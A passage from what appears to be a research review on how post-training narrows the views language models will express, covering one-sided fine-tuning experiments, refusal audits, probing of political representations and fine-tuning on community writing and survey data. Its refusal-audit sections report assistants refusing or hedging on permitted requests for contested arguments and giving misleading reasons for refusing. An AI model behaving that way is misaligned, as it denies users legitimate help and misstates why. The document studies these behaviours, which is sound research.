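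A similar result comes from much larger commercial models. In an informal update, *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026), an interpretability team at Google DeepMind applied only supervised fine-tuning to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The resulting models closely resembled the production models on tests of refusals, unsafe answers, cheating and behaviour in alignment dilemmas. The tests didn't cover moral opinions, and the team doesn't extend its conclusion to other model families.

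Preference training may still matter more than these results suggest. WildChat's answers came from GPT-3.5, which had itself gone through preference training, so a model that copies them may indirectly pick up the effects of that training. Bhatia and colleagues also measured only default behaviour, so their results don't show whether a model that stops opposing immigration by default can still argue for closing the border when asked.

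### Training a model towards one side

Dierking and colleagues measured both default behaviour and steerability. They took GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4, trained copies of each to favour one side of a value disagreement, and tested these copies throughout training. (GPT-4.1 mini was already an assistant, so for that model the experiment shows the effect of further post-training.)

Their questions came from CDEval, a benchmark of 2,953 everyday decisions with two reasonable options each. GPT-4 wrote the questions, and research students checked them. The benchmark covers six dimensions that the social psychologist Geert Hofstede used to describe differences between national cultures. One question asks whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open, which reflects attitudes to uncertainty. Another asks whether to defend one's view against a team leader or defer to the leader's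 experience, which reflects attitudes to authority. Each model had 12 runs, one for each side of each dimension. The researchers kept all questions about work and family out of training, along with a third of the others, to see whether the effects would spread to new topics.

In the steerability test, the prompt stated a principle, such as prioritising personal choice, and told the model to follow it without exception. A question counted as steerable only if the model chose the right option under each of two opposing principles. Random choices would therefore score 25% on average, and a model that ignored the principle would score 0%. The recognition test was almost identical, but the prompt asked which option better matched the principle.

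After SFT, the Llama models chose the trained side by default on almost every held-out question, and steerability fell from 88% to 0.9%. Steerability was also about 1% on work and family questions. SFT used only neutral questions, so the effect spread to new topics and to prompts instructing the models to give the opposite answer.

Dierking and colleagues also removed the answer options and asked the models to explain their view in a few sentences. A judge model, GPT-5.6-Luna, rated these free-form answers on a seven-point scale where 4 is balanced. In the table, 7 means full agreement with the trained side for default answers, and full agreement with the opposing side for answers where the prompt asked for that side.

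| Training updates | Steerable questions, multiple choice | Default free-form answers | Free-form answers when told to take the opposing side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 4.00 | 6.28 |
| 48 | 27% | 5.54 | 5.94 |
| 1,314 | 0.7% | 6.11 | 4.89 |
| End of training | 0.9% | 6.09 | 5.12 |

The models' ability to argue for the opposing side declined later and much less than their ability to select it. After 1,314 updates, they almost always picked the trained option even when told to pick the other one. When they wrote freely under a similar instruction, their answers still leaned towards the opposing side on average. GPT-4.1 mini's free-form steerability also stayed high through most of training, then fell at the last two checkpoints. All training used multiple-choice questions, so some of the loss was probably a habit tied to that format. A researcher who tested only multiple choice could wrongly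 conclude that a model had lost a view it could still argue for.

### Separating default collapse from steerability loss

The DPO runs on GPT-4.1 mini show most clearly that a model's default can collapse without much loss of steerability. The default collapsed almost completely at every β, but steerability stayed above 80% at β = 0.5 and fell below 25% at β = 20. Either setting would have given a developer a firm default, but β = 20 would have left users who need something else much less able to steer the model.

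RLHF on Llama-3.1 gave less consistent results. The models chose the trained side on 52% of neutral questions at β = 5, 69% at β = 20, and around 90% at most higher settings. Multiple-choice steerability declined at every β, and faster at larger ones. In free-form answers, however, steerability ended lowest at β = 10 (4.31) and was higher at β = 1,000 (5.38). At β = 10, training had mostly failed to move the model's default from the side it already favoured, and the judge accepted only 69% of the free-form answers as usable. Some of the lost steerability may therefore be general damage from the training rather than an effect of favouring one side. A control trained for equally long on evenly divided answers would help to distinguish the two.

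The RLHF models also tended to put less than half of their probability on the two answer letters, so their multiple-choice scores reflect only a small part of their likely output. This is less of a concern for SFT. In the six Llama runs that kept at least 80% of their probability on the letters, steerability was still no higher than 0.9%.

These experiments also show what can happen to a minority among the annotators. Dierking and colleagues simulated disagreement by reversing the preferred answer on a random 25% of the training questions. The resulting reward models still scored the majority's side higher on almost every question, including new ones. At β = 1,000, default collapse reached 93%, compared with 92% when the labels were unanimous. With a 55–45 split, it reached 70%. Each question had only one label, so the reward model had no direct evidence about which questions people disagreed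 on. It could learn which side usually won, and it applied that side nearly everywhere. A quarter of the annotators can thus have almost no influence on the model's default. (The paper also proposes a training objective that sets a target share for each perspective in advance.)

### Failed recognition and refusal

When a trained model fails to answer from a requested perspective, it may not recognise which answer fits, or it may recognise the answer and still give the other one, which looks like refusal. Dierking and colleagues compared the steering and recognition results question by question. Most steering failures came with a recognition failure, and only a small share looked like refusal. In the Llama models, recognition fell from 76% to 11% during supervised fine-tuning.

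But the models may still have represented which answer belonged to which side. Random choices would have scored 25%, so a score of 11% suggests that the models usually picked the same option whichever principle the prompt stated. Each model had received more than 1,300 training updates that all favoured the same side, and may have kept choosing that side even when the prompt required a different answer. The free-form results support this reading, because a model could hardly argue for the opposing side without some representation of it.

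Recognition, as this test measures it, isn't necessary for steering either. Before the one-sided training, Llama-3.1 followed both principles on 88% of the questions but recognised the matching options on only 76%, so it must have followed both on at least half of the questions where recognition failed.

### Repairing steerability with recognition questions

The loss was largely reversible. When Dierking and colleagues trained the final SFT versions of Llama on recognition questions alone, recognition and steerability both passed 90% after a small number of updates. By the end of this training, after about twice as many updates as the SFT, recognition was 94% and steerability 95%, while the models still chose the trained side on 90% of neutral questions. This share was lower in two of the 12 runs, at 74% for the model trained to favour achievement and material success and 35% for the one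 trained towards a short-term outlook.

Some of this gain may come from transfer between similarly worded prompts, but the free-form results suggest that it was not the only cause. The free-form prompts listed no options and instructed the model to write as though the viewpoint were its own. On these prompts, the average steering score was 6.63 after the repair, compared with 6.28 before any one-sided training. These scores count only usable answers, which made up 87% of the total on average but 21% in one run.

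Multiple-choice steerability also ended at 95%, above its original 88%, so recognition training did more than reverse the damage. It probably taught the models to pay closer attention to a principle in the prompt. The recognition questions show which options belong to the opposing side but contain no arguments for it, so the models must have drawn on what they already represented to write in its favour.

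### A test with political and religious groups

The choices in CDEval, such as whether to plan a trip in detail, are not minority moral positions. A smaller experiment by Dierking and colleagues came closer to real moral and political disagreement by using Pew's survey data. They selected 719 questions on which more than 65% of very liberal Democrats took one side and more than 65% of very conservative Republicans took the other, and 97 questions that divided atheists and Protestants by the same threshold. They then trained a model towards each group's majority answers.

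| Measure | Before | After one-sided training | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political questions: recognition | 13% | 33% | 64% |
| Political questions: steerability | 46% | 31% | 66% |
| Religious questions: recognition | 14% | 19% | 78% |
| Religious questions: steerability | 42% | 32% | 78% |

Default collapse was again strong, at 93% for politics and 89% for religion, and it barely changed during the repair. But steerability fell by only 15 points for politics and 10 for religion, while recognition rose. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that models become less steerable because they lose recognition, although the religious results come from only 50 held-out questions.

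The low starting scores may be more important for minority views. Before any of this training, the model already gave the liberal group's answer to 82% of the political questions, and it followed the instructions for both groups on fewer than half. Most of what made it hard to steer came from its pretraining or from any post-training it had already received. The recognition training then raised its scores well above their starting level. "Repair" is therefore only partly the right word, because the model gained an ability it had not previously shown on these questions.

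Even this experiment always targeted a group's majority position, so it left out dissenters within each group and any view that both groups mostly reject. Recognition training may be less effective for such a view if the model represents it weakly.

The training was also more extreme than commercial practice. Dierking and colleagues trained each copy on several hundred prompts that all favoured the same side of a single value. Developers mix many tasks and objectives, and they commonly include examples of the model following a user's instructions or playing a role, which could protect steerability. Dierking and colleagues present their result as a controlled test, not as a description of released models. They also ran each configuration only once, so the size of the effects could vary with the random seed.

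### How helpfulness training wears down concern for animals

A study of concern for animals used more ordinary post-training data and a value closer to a minority moral position, but the researchers first had to train that concern into the model. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) developed the method in *Alignment midtraining for animals*. It trains Llama 3.1 8B on about 3,000 synthetic documents written in the style of institutional reports. The documents present attention to animal welfare as a normal part of competent work, without telling the reader to care about animals. Many describe this attention as something that comes naturally to AI assistants.

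To measure the effect, Brazilek and Tidmarsh wrote ANIMA, a set of questions about situations that involve animals. A second model grades each answer pass or fail on whichever of 13 criteria are relevant, such as whether the answer considers the animals' interests and whether it offers less harmful alternatives. The original base model scored 10.2%, and generic fine-tuning raised its score to 17–20%. Most of the concern for animals in the later experiments therefore came from the added documents.

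Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Helpfulness Hurts*, took a model trained this way and fine-tuned copies on 5,000 examples of either general helpfulness or programming. On 30 English questions, the score fell from 60.2% to 35.7% after helpfulness training. After programming training it was 65.2%, not a significant change. The helpfulness examples were all in English, but the score on questions in other languages also fell, from 38.6% to 22.9%.

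One question came from a landowner in Australia who was considering culling the wild horses on a cattle and sheep property. The model trained on helpfulness recommended culling and fencing and gave a cost per head. The model trained on programming also listed culling as perhaps the most effective option, but it mentioned that killing the horses humanely is difficult and suggested fertility control and relocation.

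Seawell and colleagues suggest that general helpfulness and concern for animals draw on overlapping parts of the model's internal representations, while programming is largely separate. They did not examine those representations. Because they used only two kinds of training data, they also can't tell whether helpfulness examples are unusually harmful or programming examples unusually harmless.

General damage to the model may explain part of the drop. The helpfulness dataset contains known errors, and 2 of 20 sampled outputs from the resulting model were garbled. Its score also fell from 56% to 22% on control questions, which test whether it expresses concern only for things that could plausibly be sentient. The programming model scored 78% on these questions. A loss of concern for animals would not obviously lower this score.

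Reinforcement learning reduced the ANIMA score further, to 15.4% with helpfulness data and 30.3% with programming data, using only 1,500 examples. The two runs used different reward models, so the difference in data may not explain the gap. Brazilek and Tidmarsh had earlier found the opposite pattern: SFT greatly lowered the score and reinforcement learning did not, even though they also used a general helpfulness reward model from OpenAssistant. It is therefore unclear which stage weakens a value of this kind more.

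The loss doesn't necessarily grow with more training. In another of their experiments, which began with the assistant version of Llama, training on 2,500 ordinary instruction examples cut the score from 76.8% to 47.9%. After 5,000 examples the score was 52.2%, slightly higher than after 2,500.

Seawell and colleagues say helpfulness training may have suppressed concern for animals without destroying it, though they also describe the training as overwriting moral reasoning. Their results fit either account. ANIMA mostly tests whether a model raises animals' interests when answering a practical question, so a model that had learned to give brief, practical answers would score lower even if it could still argue for those interests. Seawell and colleagues did not ask the weakened models to answer as someone who cares deeply about animals, or test whether the models could recognise what such a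 person would say.

These results are harder to apply to views that come from ordinary pretraining because of how the model acquired its concern. A value learned from 3,000 similar documents shortly before fine-tuning may be easier to remove than one that many authors expressed over many years. But the documents also linked this value to AI assistants, which most human writing about animal ethics does not do, and that link may have made the value more likely to survive in an assistant's answers.

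## When a model fails to voice a view, is it unable or unwilling?

The tests of concern for animals did not show whether the weakened models had become unable to voice that concern or only unwilling. A model is unable if no rewording of the request would get it to voice the view, and unwilling if another prompt would. "Unwilling" describes a pattern of outputs and doesn't imply that the model has intentions. Dierking and colleagues used recognition questions to try to distinguish inability from unwillingness in models they had trained themselves. For released assistants, the evidence comes from audits of their refusals and measurements of their internal activity.

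### Refused, hedged and altered answers

Suppose someone asks an assistant for a speech arguing that killing animals for food is gravely wrong. The assistant may refuse. It may hedge, writing the speech but spending half of it on farmers' livelihoods and the nutritional value of meat. Or it may replace the requested view with a milder one, for example by writing a passionate speech against factory farming that ends by recommending meat from well-kept animals. A reader who doesn't know the original view might not notice the replacement.

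A refusal rate misses the last two outcomes. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), a study of how models describe political figures, calls refusal "hard" censorship and selective omission "soft" censorship, and needed a separate procedure to detect each. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) had models edit and draft social media posts on contested topics, then used another model to filter out refusals. The filter accepted any text that could be a post, whatever it said. This rule suits a study of how AI changes people's posts, but an audit using this rule would count the speech about factory farming as a success.

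Some developers say that their assistants should argue for contested views on request. Under the 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, assistants should be neutral by default but present perspectives from anywhere on the spectrum of opinion when a user asks. In the same year, Anthropic published an evaluation of political even-handedness. It uses matching requests from opposing sides of a dispute to check whether a model helps both equally, with separate measures for refusals and for mentioning opposing perspectives. Under such policies, refusing to write the speech about animals would be a fault, so we can't assume that a refusal reflects what the developer wanted. But a model could do well on a test built from opposing pairs and still never argue for a view that both sides reject.

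### Which requests assistants refuse

SpeechMap is an open project that tracks how models respond to requests for help with controversial speech. For example, when GPT-4o was asked for a passionate speech in favour of permanently barring felons from voting, it replied only that it couldn't help. Across its whole test set, SpeechMap classed 63.6% of responses as complete, 28.3% as denials and 7.4% as evasive. These shares moved by less than 0.2 percentage points when the project changed the model that classifies responses. The figures pool many models and topics, so they show that refusal is common but not how any one current assistant behaves.

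Paired requests give better evidence of the cause. According to AIM Research's *Grok Snaps ChatGPT Hides and One Hacker Logged It All*, an April 2025 article about SpeechMap, models complied with 61% of requests to argue for traditional gender roles and 92.6% of requests to argue for reversed ones. Inability is unlikely to explain this gap, because human writing surely contains many more arguments for traditional roles than for reversed ones.

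*Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, published in July 2026 by the Oversight Board, the body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, supports a similar inference. Models refused 14% of requests for critical flyers and poems about places with permissive speech laws, and 34% of those about places with restrictive ones. When the prompts asked for opinions instead, the Board found no such gap. If the models knew too little about restrictive countries to criticise them, the gap should have appeared in the opinion questions too. The Board could not establish the cause, and it warned that the reasons models give for refusing may mislead users.

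*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how unreliable a model's stated reason for refusing can be. Asked to criticise Islam, GPT-5.5 replied that it couldn't help with a blanket attack on "any religion". Asked to criticise Christianity, it wrote a ten-point critique. The reply about Islam did include some criticism, mostly of governments and extremist movements, and offered a stronger critique if the user wanted one. That reply therefore combined a refusal, hedging and a changed target, and the offer suggests that GPT-5.5 could have written what the user asked for.

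Phan and colleagues gave models many pairs of this kind, such as socialism and capitalism, and had GPT-5.5 score the answers for helpfulness and sentiment. The helpfulness score is low for refusals and heavy hedging. The sentiment score is low when the two answers in a pair use different rhetoric, such as caveats on only one side.

| Model | Helpfulness score | Sentiment score |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 87.6% | 47.4% |
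| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 82.9% | 31.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78.8% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.3% | 38.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.8% | 40.5% |
| Grok 4.3 | 71.5% | 25.2% |
| Qwen3 14B | 51.6% | 20.9% |

Mistral Medium was more helpful than Gemini but less consistent in its rhetoric, so a model that seldom refuses may still treat some views worse than others. GPT-5.5 also judged its own answers, but the ranking of models stayed the same with other judges. The results for the two Grok models suggest that an old audit can be a poor guide to a company's newer models. The Future of Free Speech, a think tank, ranked Grok 4 as the most open model in 2025, ahead of GPT-5, after testing models with more than 500 prompts. But Grok 4.3 was less helpful than most of its competitors by Phan and colleagues' measure.

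The researchers also trained Qwen3 14B with reinforcement learning on about 1,000 prompts, and its helpfulness score rose from 51.6% to 95.1%. The reward came from a judge's scores, so the model had to write the arguments itself rather than copy finished ones. This is good evidence that Qwen had been mostly unwilling, at least on these topics, which are all well-known disputes with plenty of published argument on both sides.

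### Neutral answers and missing answers

How researchers count refusals can change what they conclude about a model's range of views. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) measured mirroring, the tendency of an assistant's stance to shift with the user's political identity. On abortion, DeepSeek's mirroring slope was 1.53 among genuine answers but 0.36 when each refusal counted as a centrist answer. Claude's fell from 0.30 to 0.02, while GPT's barely changed, from 0.79 to 0.70. The study therefore treats refusals as missing answers. Scoring them as centrist would suggest that Claude gave everyone the same moderate opinion on abortion, although it had often refused to give one. There were almost no refusals in the study's control condition, which used personas.

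Neutral answers can also nearly disappear when the prompt supplies a perspective. In *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (2026), models chose the neutral option for 37.93% of questions by default. That share fell to 1.92% under one political framing and below 1% under the extreme authoritarian and libertarian framings. The models were therefore able to take sides on nearly all the questions they had answered neutrally. But more extreme prompts did not always produce more extreme answers. The study suggests that safety training may make models resist extreme prompts, or that each increase in a prompt's extremity may have less effect than the last.

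Models can fail to voice a view without refusing or hedging. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) gave models ideological personas and had them take the Political Compass Test, which places people on an economic axis and an authoritarian–libertarian axis. The models almost always answered, but for some personas the answers pointed in the wrong direction, possibly because the test's scoring doesn't match how the models combine "authoritarian" with "left". Richer persona descriptions helped larger models get closer to the economic extremes but made little difference to smaller ones, so the smaller models' failure seems to reflect limited ability more than unwillingness.

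In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) found that many of the models' positions shifted with the prompt. On disputes between countries with different languages, models tended to side with the country whose language the prompt used. But none of the prompting techniques they tried changed the models' stances on the blockade of Qatar or the oppression of Palestinians. Another prompt might still work, and changing a model's stance is a different task from getting it to write in the voice of someone who disagrees. Outputs alone can't show whether a model is unable or unwilling in such cases, nor can they explain the very low scores that assistants got on conspiracy beliefs in SimBench. This is one reason to study the models' internals.

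### How a direction can stand for a concept

As a language model processes a text, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. In Llama 3.1 8B, the list has 4,096 numbers. We can treat it as a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions, where a concept such as goodness may correspond to a direction. To find this direction, researchers collect pairs of opposite words, such as "good" and "bad", and calculate

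direction = average of (activations for positive word − activations for negative word).

They can then use cosine similarity, which runs from −1 to 1, to measure how closely another word matches that direction. Suppose each word were represented by only two numbers, with (3, 1) for "good" and (1, 1) for "bad". The direction from "bad" to "good" would be (2, 0). A word at (2, 2) would score 0.71, meaning it leans towards "good", while a word at (−1, 1) would score −0.71.

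Researchers can also train a probe, a simple statistical model that predicts a label from the activations. If the probe does well on new examples, the activations contain information about that label, but this doesn't show that the model uses the information when it writes. Researchers can test that with activation steering, in which they add a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model generates text and see whether the output changes.

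Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, applied both methods to US politics. They had three 7-billion-parameter chat models begin a statement by each of 552 politicians, and trained probes to predict how liberal or conservative each politician's voting record was. The best probes' predictions had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with the real scores of politicians left out of training. When the researchers shuffled the scores, the correlation was about 0.15.

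The same probes, with no further training, also ranked 400 news outlets by political slant, with correlations between 0.72 and 0.80, which suggests that the models had not merely memorised facts about famous politicians. Adding the directions to the activations moved the models' essays to the left or right, although very strong steering made the text incoherent. So these models had a fairly general representation of the liberal–conservative axis, and it affected what they wrote. Nourji (2026) has since extended the approach to the European Parliament, again with a left–right axis. Hu, Yang and colleagues, in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, warn that a single axis can mix several political concepts.

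### What a persona changes inside a model

If a persona changed only a model's choice of words, the relations between concepts inside the model should stay about the same. Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026), in *Persona Perspectives*, tested this by telling eight post-trained models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, to respond as a liberal Democrat or a conservative Republican. For each persona separately, they recorded activations for 9,493 common words and built 33 axes from word pairs, including liberal–conservative and good–bad.

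In Llama 3.1 8B without a persona, a word's position on the liberal–conservative axis was unrelated to its position on the good–bad axis (r = .02). Words that leaned "liberal" also leaned "good" under the liberal persona (r = .75), while words that leaned "conservative" leaned "good" under the conservative persona (r = .79). "Hard", as opposed to "soft", also moved closer to "good" under the conservative persona, and "collective" was closer to "good" under the liberal one.

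Kozlowski and colleagues then checked whether these changes resembled real partisan language. They trained small word models from scratch on liberal or conservative news, podcasts and campaign emails, with 69 million tokens for each side, and measured how the associations between axes differed by side. Across the eight language models, the differences between personas correlated with these differences in partisan text at an average of r = .64. A one-sentence persona therefore changes many associations at once, roughly as training on a side's own writing would.

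This is somewhat reassuring about stereotypes, because the text came from each side's own outlets. But outlets and campaigns are more partisan than most voters, and the largest change was in warmth towards one's own political side, which any outsider could predict. The researchers also measured activations at the last token before the answer, so the measurements may partly reflect the answer the model is about to give. Averaging over more of the prompt gave the same pattern, about half as strong.

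They also trained probes, without a persona, to tell acceptable actions from unacceptable ones, using uncontroversial examples such as lying to a supervisor about being sick. They then applied the probes to contested actions that conservatives tend to endorse. Depending on the type of probe, the median probability of "acceptable" was 3% to 21% under the liberal persona and 67% to 97% under the conservative one. On these moral questions, the persona changed how the model represented the action as well as what it wrote.

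Even under the conservative persona, the model rarely denied climate change, and probes for truth marked many controversial conservative claims as false. If the model had represented these claims as true but not stated them in its answers, the probe results should have differed from the answers, and they did not. Rarely denying climate change is not necessarily an error, though, because many real conservatives accept that the climate is changing.

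### Does refusal reveal a missing representation?

In *Beyond the Surface*, Kabir, Esterling and Dong (2025) argue that some political refusals come from inability. They compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Gemma-2-9B-IT on 126 political statements, telling each model to answer as a liberal or a conservative. Gemma took up both personas fairly readily, but Llama often refused to answer as a conservative, especially on divisive social topics. When they added a conservative direction to each model's activations, Gemma's answers became more conservative, while the main effect on Llama was more refusals.

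To look for the cause, the researchers used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break a model's activations down into a small number of active features, each ideally corresponding to a recognisable concept. On average, a statement activated 7.3 times as many features in Gemma as in Llama. When they switched off 71 political features in Gemma, it began to refuse on most topics. In the paper's 2026 revision, *When Models Refuse*, Kabir concludes that Llama's refusals stem from "a capability deficit rather than sophisticated safety guardrails".

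The experiment on Gemma shows that damaging a model's political features can produce refusals, so a refusal doesn't prove that the model could have answered. The experiment is weaker evidence about Llama. Switching off 71 unrelated features would help to show whether any damage of that size has the same effect. The figure of 7.3 also counts every feature that a statement activated, political or not, and depends on each autoencoder's training. Gemma had only about twice as many features as Llama that were more active for one side's answers than for the other's.

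Kozlowski and colleagues' results are also evidence against a general deficit. Their main model was the same version of Llama, and under a conservative persona its associations shifted towards those in conservative text about as much as other models' did. Llama may therefore represent a conservative outlook well enough but have learned to refuse when a prompt combines that outlook with a divisive topic. Or it may represent the outlook only in broad terms, without the detail needed to answer particular questions. The two studies used different prompts and measurements, so comparing them can't establish which explanation is right.

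### Present in the activations, absent from the output

Even a clear direction may have no effect on what a model writes. *From Geometry to Behavior* (Xu, 2026) compared base and post-trained versions of seven models and found a direction for explaining by analogy in every base model. Adding the direction had little effect on the output of the Gemma 2 base models, whose pretraining included no instruction data, but had some effect on the Qwen 2.5 base models, whose pretraining did include such data. The direction was also nearly the same before and after post-training in Qwen (cosine similarities of 0.94 to 0.97) but changed a good deal in Gemma (0.37 to 0.66).

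Instruction training may thus make usable something that pretraining left inactive, rather than erase it. However, Xu's evidence covers only three model families, which differ in much more than their exposure to instructions. Steering is also a poor substitute for prompting. In the post-trained Gemma 2 9B, steering raised the quality score from 3.22 to 3.94 out of 5, but asking for an analogy raised it to 4.54. A Gemma base model that doesn't respond to steering might still write a good analogy when the preceding text calls for one.

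*The Neutral Mask* (2026) makes a related argument about politics. It compares the base and post-trained versions of one model and finds that features for policy positions do not account for the offset between them. It argues that post-training gives the model a neutral manner but leaves its partisan structure in place.

Some kinds of training damage a model's ability to play a persona. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o, to write insecure code, then had them answer the Moral Foundations Questionnaire as various personas. A measure of how consistently a model answered as the same persona fell by 65% on average, and differences between personas rose by 55%, beyond the range seen in 13 other models. Training on secure code did much less harm. The models trained on insecure code still answered the questions but played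 each persona less consistently, which unwillingness does not explain well.

### From two parties to a rare view

Liberals and conservatives are large groups, and the probing studies depended on how much both have written and how well researchers have measured them. Nobody has comparable voting records, or 69 million tokens of sorted text, for people who think killing animals for food is gravely wrong. The liberal–conservative divide also appears constantly in a language model's training text, which may be why the direction is so clear. A rarer view may have no direction of its own. It might share one with a more common concern, such as opposition to cruelty, and a probe would then give the same reading for both.

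Finding a view represented in a model's activations would not show that a prompt can elicit it. The model might use that representation to summarise an essay defending the view but not to write one. No experiment can test every possible prompt, so a finding that a view is out of reach applies only to the prompts someone has tried.

Kozlowski and colleagues' method could be adapted to a rare moral view. A researcher could train a probe on ordinary right and wrong actions, prompt the model as someone who thinks killing animals is gravely wrong, and check whether the probe's reading for "I cooked a steak for my family" moves towards "unacceptable". The model would then write a speech in that persona. If the reading moved but the speech only recommended kinder farms, the model would more likely be unwilling than unable. If neither changed, it would more likely be unable, although a badly chosen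 probe could give the same result.

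## Does fine-tuning retrieve a minority position or teach it?

When no prompt brings out a view, a researcher can still train the model to express it. In a narrow sense this nearly always works, because a model trained on enough answers of one kind will keep giving answers of that kind. But this success doesn't show whether the training retrieved a view the model already represented, by making it easier to reach, or taught the model a view it lacked. Knowing the training method doesn't settle the question. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that supervised fine-tuning can do either, depending on the examples.

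Researchers have mainly trained models on either a community's own writing or its survey answers. The writing contains the members' vocabulary and reasons along with their opinions. The survey answers measure opinions much more carefully but contain no reasons.

### Training on a community's own writing

*CommunityLM* (Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues, 2022) fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2, a small base model (124 million parameters), on 4.7 million tweets from Republican Twitter users and another copy on the same number from Democratic ones. Each copy then generated 1,000 continuations of each prompt, such as "Dr. Anthony Fauci is the", and a classifier scored how positive they were. The paper used these scores to predict which party's supporters felt more warmly towards each of 30 people and groups in an April 2020 election survey. The table gives each method's accuracy with its best-performing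 prompt wording.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always answering "Democrats" | 70.0% |
| GPT-2, prompted as a Democrat or Republican | 77.3% |
| GPT-2 design, trained from scratch on the tweets | 90.7% |
| GPT-3, prompted as a Democrat or Republican | 93.3% |
| Searching the tweets for surnames and scoring them, with no language model | 93.3% |
| GPT-2, fine-tuned on the tweets | 97.3% |

Fine-tuning gave the best result, but it beat a plain search of the tweets by only about one item out of 30. Jiang and colleagues also found that, for one type of opening, 65% of the Republican model's tweets and 70% of the Democratic model's appeared word for word in the training data. Copying accurately reports what a community has said, but it isn't evidence that the model can apply the community's outlook to anything new. The models did keep some of the disagreement within each community. After "Dr.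 Fauci is a", the Republican model's most likely next words were "liar" and "joke", followed by "hero".

Comparing GPT-2 and GPT-3 suggests that one model may have to be taught views that another can produce from a prompt alone. Prompted GPT-2 did little better than always guessing the same answer, whereas prompted GPT-3 got 28 of the 30 items right without being fine-tuned on any of the tweets.

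Chalkidis and Brandl (2024), in *Llama meets EU*, extended this approach to five party groups in the European Parliament. They trained a copy of the assistant model Llama 2 13B Chat on each group's speeches, presenting each speech as an answer to "What is your opinion on [debate title]?" They then tested the copies on 22 statements from a questionnaire that helps voters find a matching party. Training moved the copies substantially towards their parties, most clearly for the Greens and the far-right group. The centre-right copy matched its party least well, although that group had the most speeches, about 25,000. Chalkidis and Brandl suggest that a party with a broad membership has no single ideology for a model to learn.

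Some of this was probably retrieval, because the assistant already knew a good deal about the parties. It refused to give its own opinion on any of the statements until the researchers changed its instructions. But when they asked what a named national party would say, it was right about 70% of the time, with 81% for Green parties and 48% for centre-right ones. (Centre-right positions may simply be harder to predict. When the two researchers tried the task themselves, they scored 90% for the German Greens and 75% for the German Christian Democrats.)

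Fine-tuning can also target one person's views rather than a community's. *Artificial intelligence and the limits of the humanities* (2023) describes an experiment in which Schwitzgebel and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on the writings of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Dennett and the model answered the same ten philosophical questions, and 425 participants tried to pick out his answer from among four by the model. Random guessing would succeed 20% of the time, and even 25 experts on Dennett's work succeeded only 51% of the time. The imitation is impressive, but Dennett was famous, and GPT-3 had probably been trained on a lot of text by and about him before the fine-tuning. Measuring what the fine-tuning added would require the experts to also judge answers from GPT-3 with only a prompt.

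### Recovering the outlook of a past period

Historians who want a model to write as someone from 1910 have a similar problem, since most of a modern model's training text comes from people with a very different outlook. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, asked GPT-4o to continue passages from books published between 1905 and 1914, then used another model to estimate when each continuation was written. The estimates for GPT-4o peaked in the twenty-first century, and giving it 20 examples instead of one did not help. Fine-tuning the smaller GPT-4o mini on about 2,000 passages made the estimates almost indistinguishable from those for real books.

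A date estimate mostly reflects style, so the researchers also tested content. They chose 250 passages on topics that people understood differently at the time, such as the disease beriberi, which writers then often blamed on a fungus. They fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on about 200 of these passages at a time and had it answer questions about the rest. Experts saw four answers to each question and tried to identify the one from a period source. They chose the real passage 56% of the time, the fine-tuned model's answer 30%, GPT-4o's 10% and the original GPT-4o mini's 4%.

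Prompting has improved since then. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 866 questions from texts published between 1831 and 1930. Some questions ask for a short passage that a particular source might have printed, such as a Quaker periodical of the 1860s on the treatment of Native Americans. On a scale where real passages average 90, GPT-4o scored 26.0 on these questions, GPT-4.1 scored 44.0, and GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra scored about 71.5, using prompts alone. The best models still exaggerate the period's style and attitudes. Their characters say "thee" and "thou" where real ones would not, and their women can be too pious.

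Fine-tuning on a few hundred examples can apparently change a model's style far more than what it is able to say. Training GPT-4.1 on 340 examples raised its score from 44.0 to 53.8, a gain slightly smaller than the 11-point gap that the researchers treat as reliable. A measure of how closely its prose resembles authentic human writing of the time rose from 11.9 to 88.4, but its score for filling in missing sentences and phrases fell from 65.6 to 38.9.

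A change of style can leave out the believer's point of view, as one question in the benchmark shows. It asks what *The Theosophical Forum*, a religious periodical, would have affirmed in 1903 about the soul after death. One wrong answer states the doctrine correctly but begins "According to Theosophical doctrine", which a believer writing for other believers had no reason to say.

### Training on survey answers

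Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) took the second route in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions*. Their dataset, SubPOP, contains 3,229 training questions from Pew's American Trends Panel. For each question, it gives the percentage of people in each of 22 US groups who chose each answer, which makes about 70,000 group-question pairs. Each group is defined by a single trait, such as region, income, party or religion.

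Each training prompt names a group and asks a question, and the training pushes the model's token probabilities for the options towards the group's real percentages. The loss for each prompt is a KL divergence:

loss = Σ human share × log(human share / model share),

where the sum runs over the options. It grows without limit as the model's share for an answer that some people give approaches zero. This matters for small minorities. Suppose that 5% of a group hold a view. With natural logarithms, a model that gives the view a probability of 0.1% has a loss of 0.148, and one that gives it 15% has a loss of 0.051. Total variation distance would rank these two models the other way round. The loss that Suh and colleagues chose therefore discourages silence about a rare view more than exaggeration of it.

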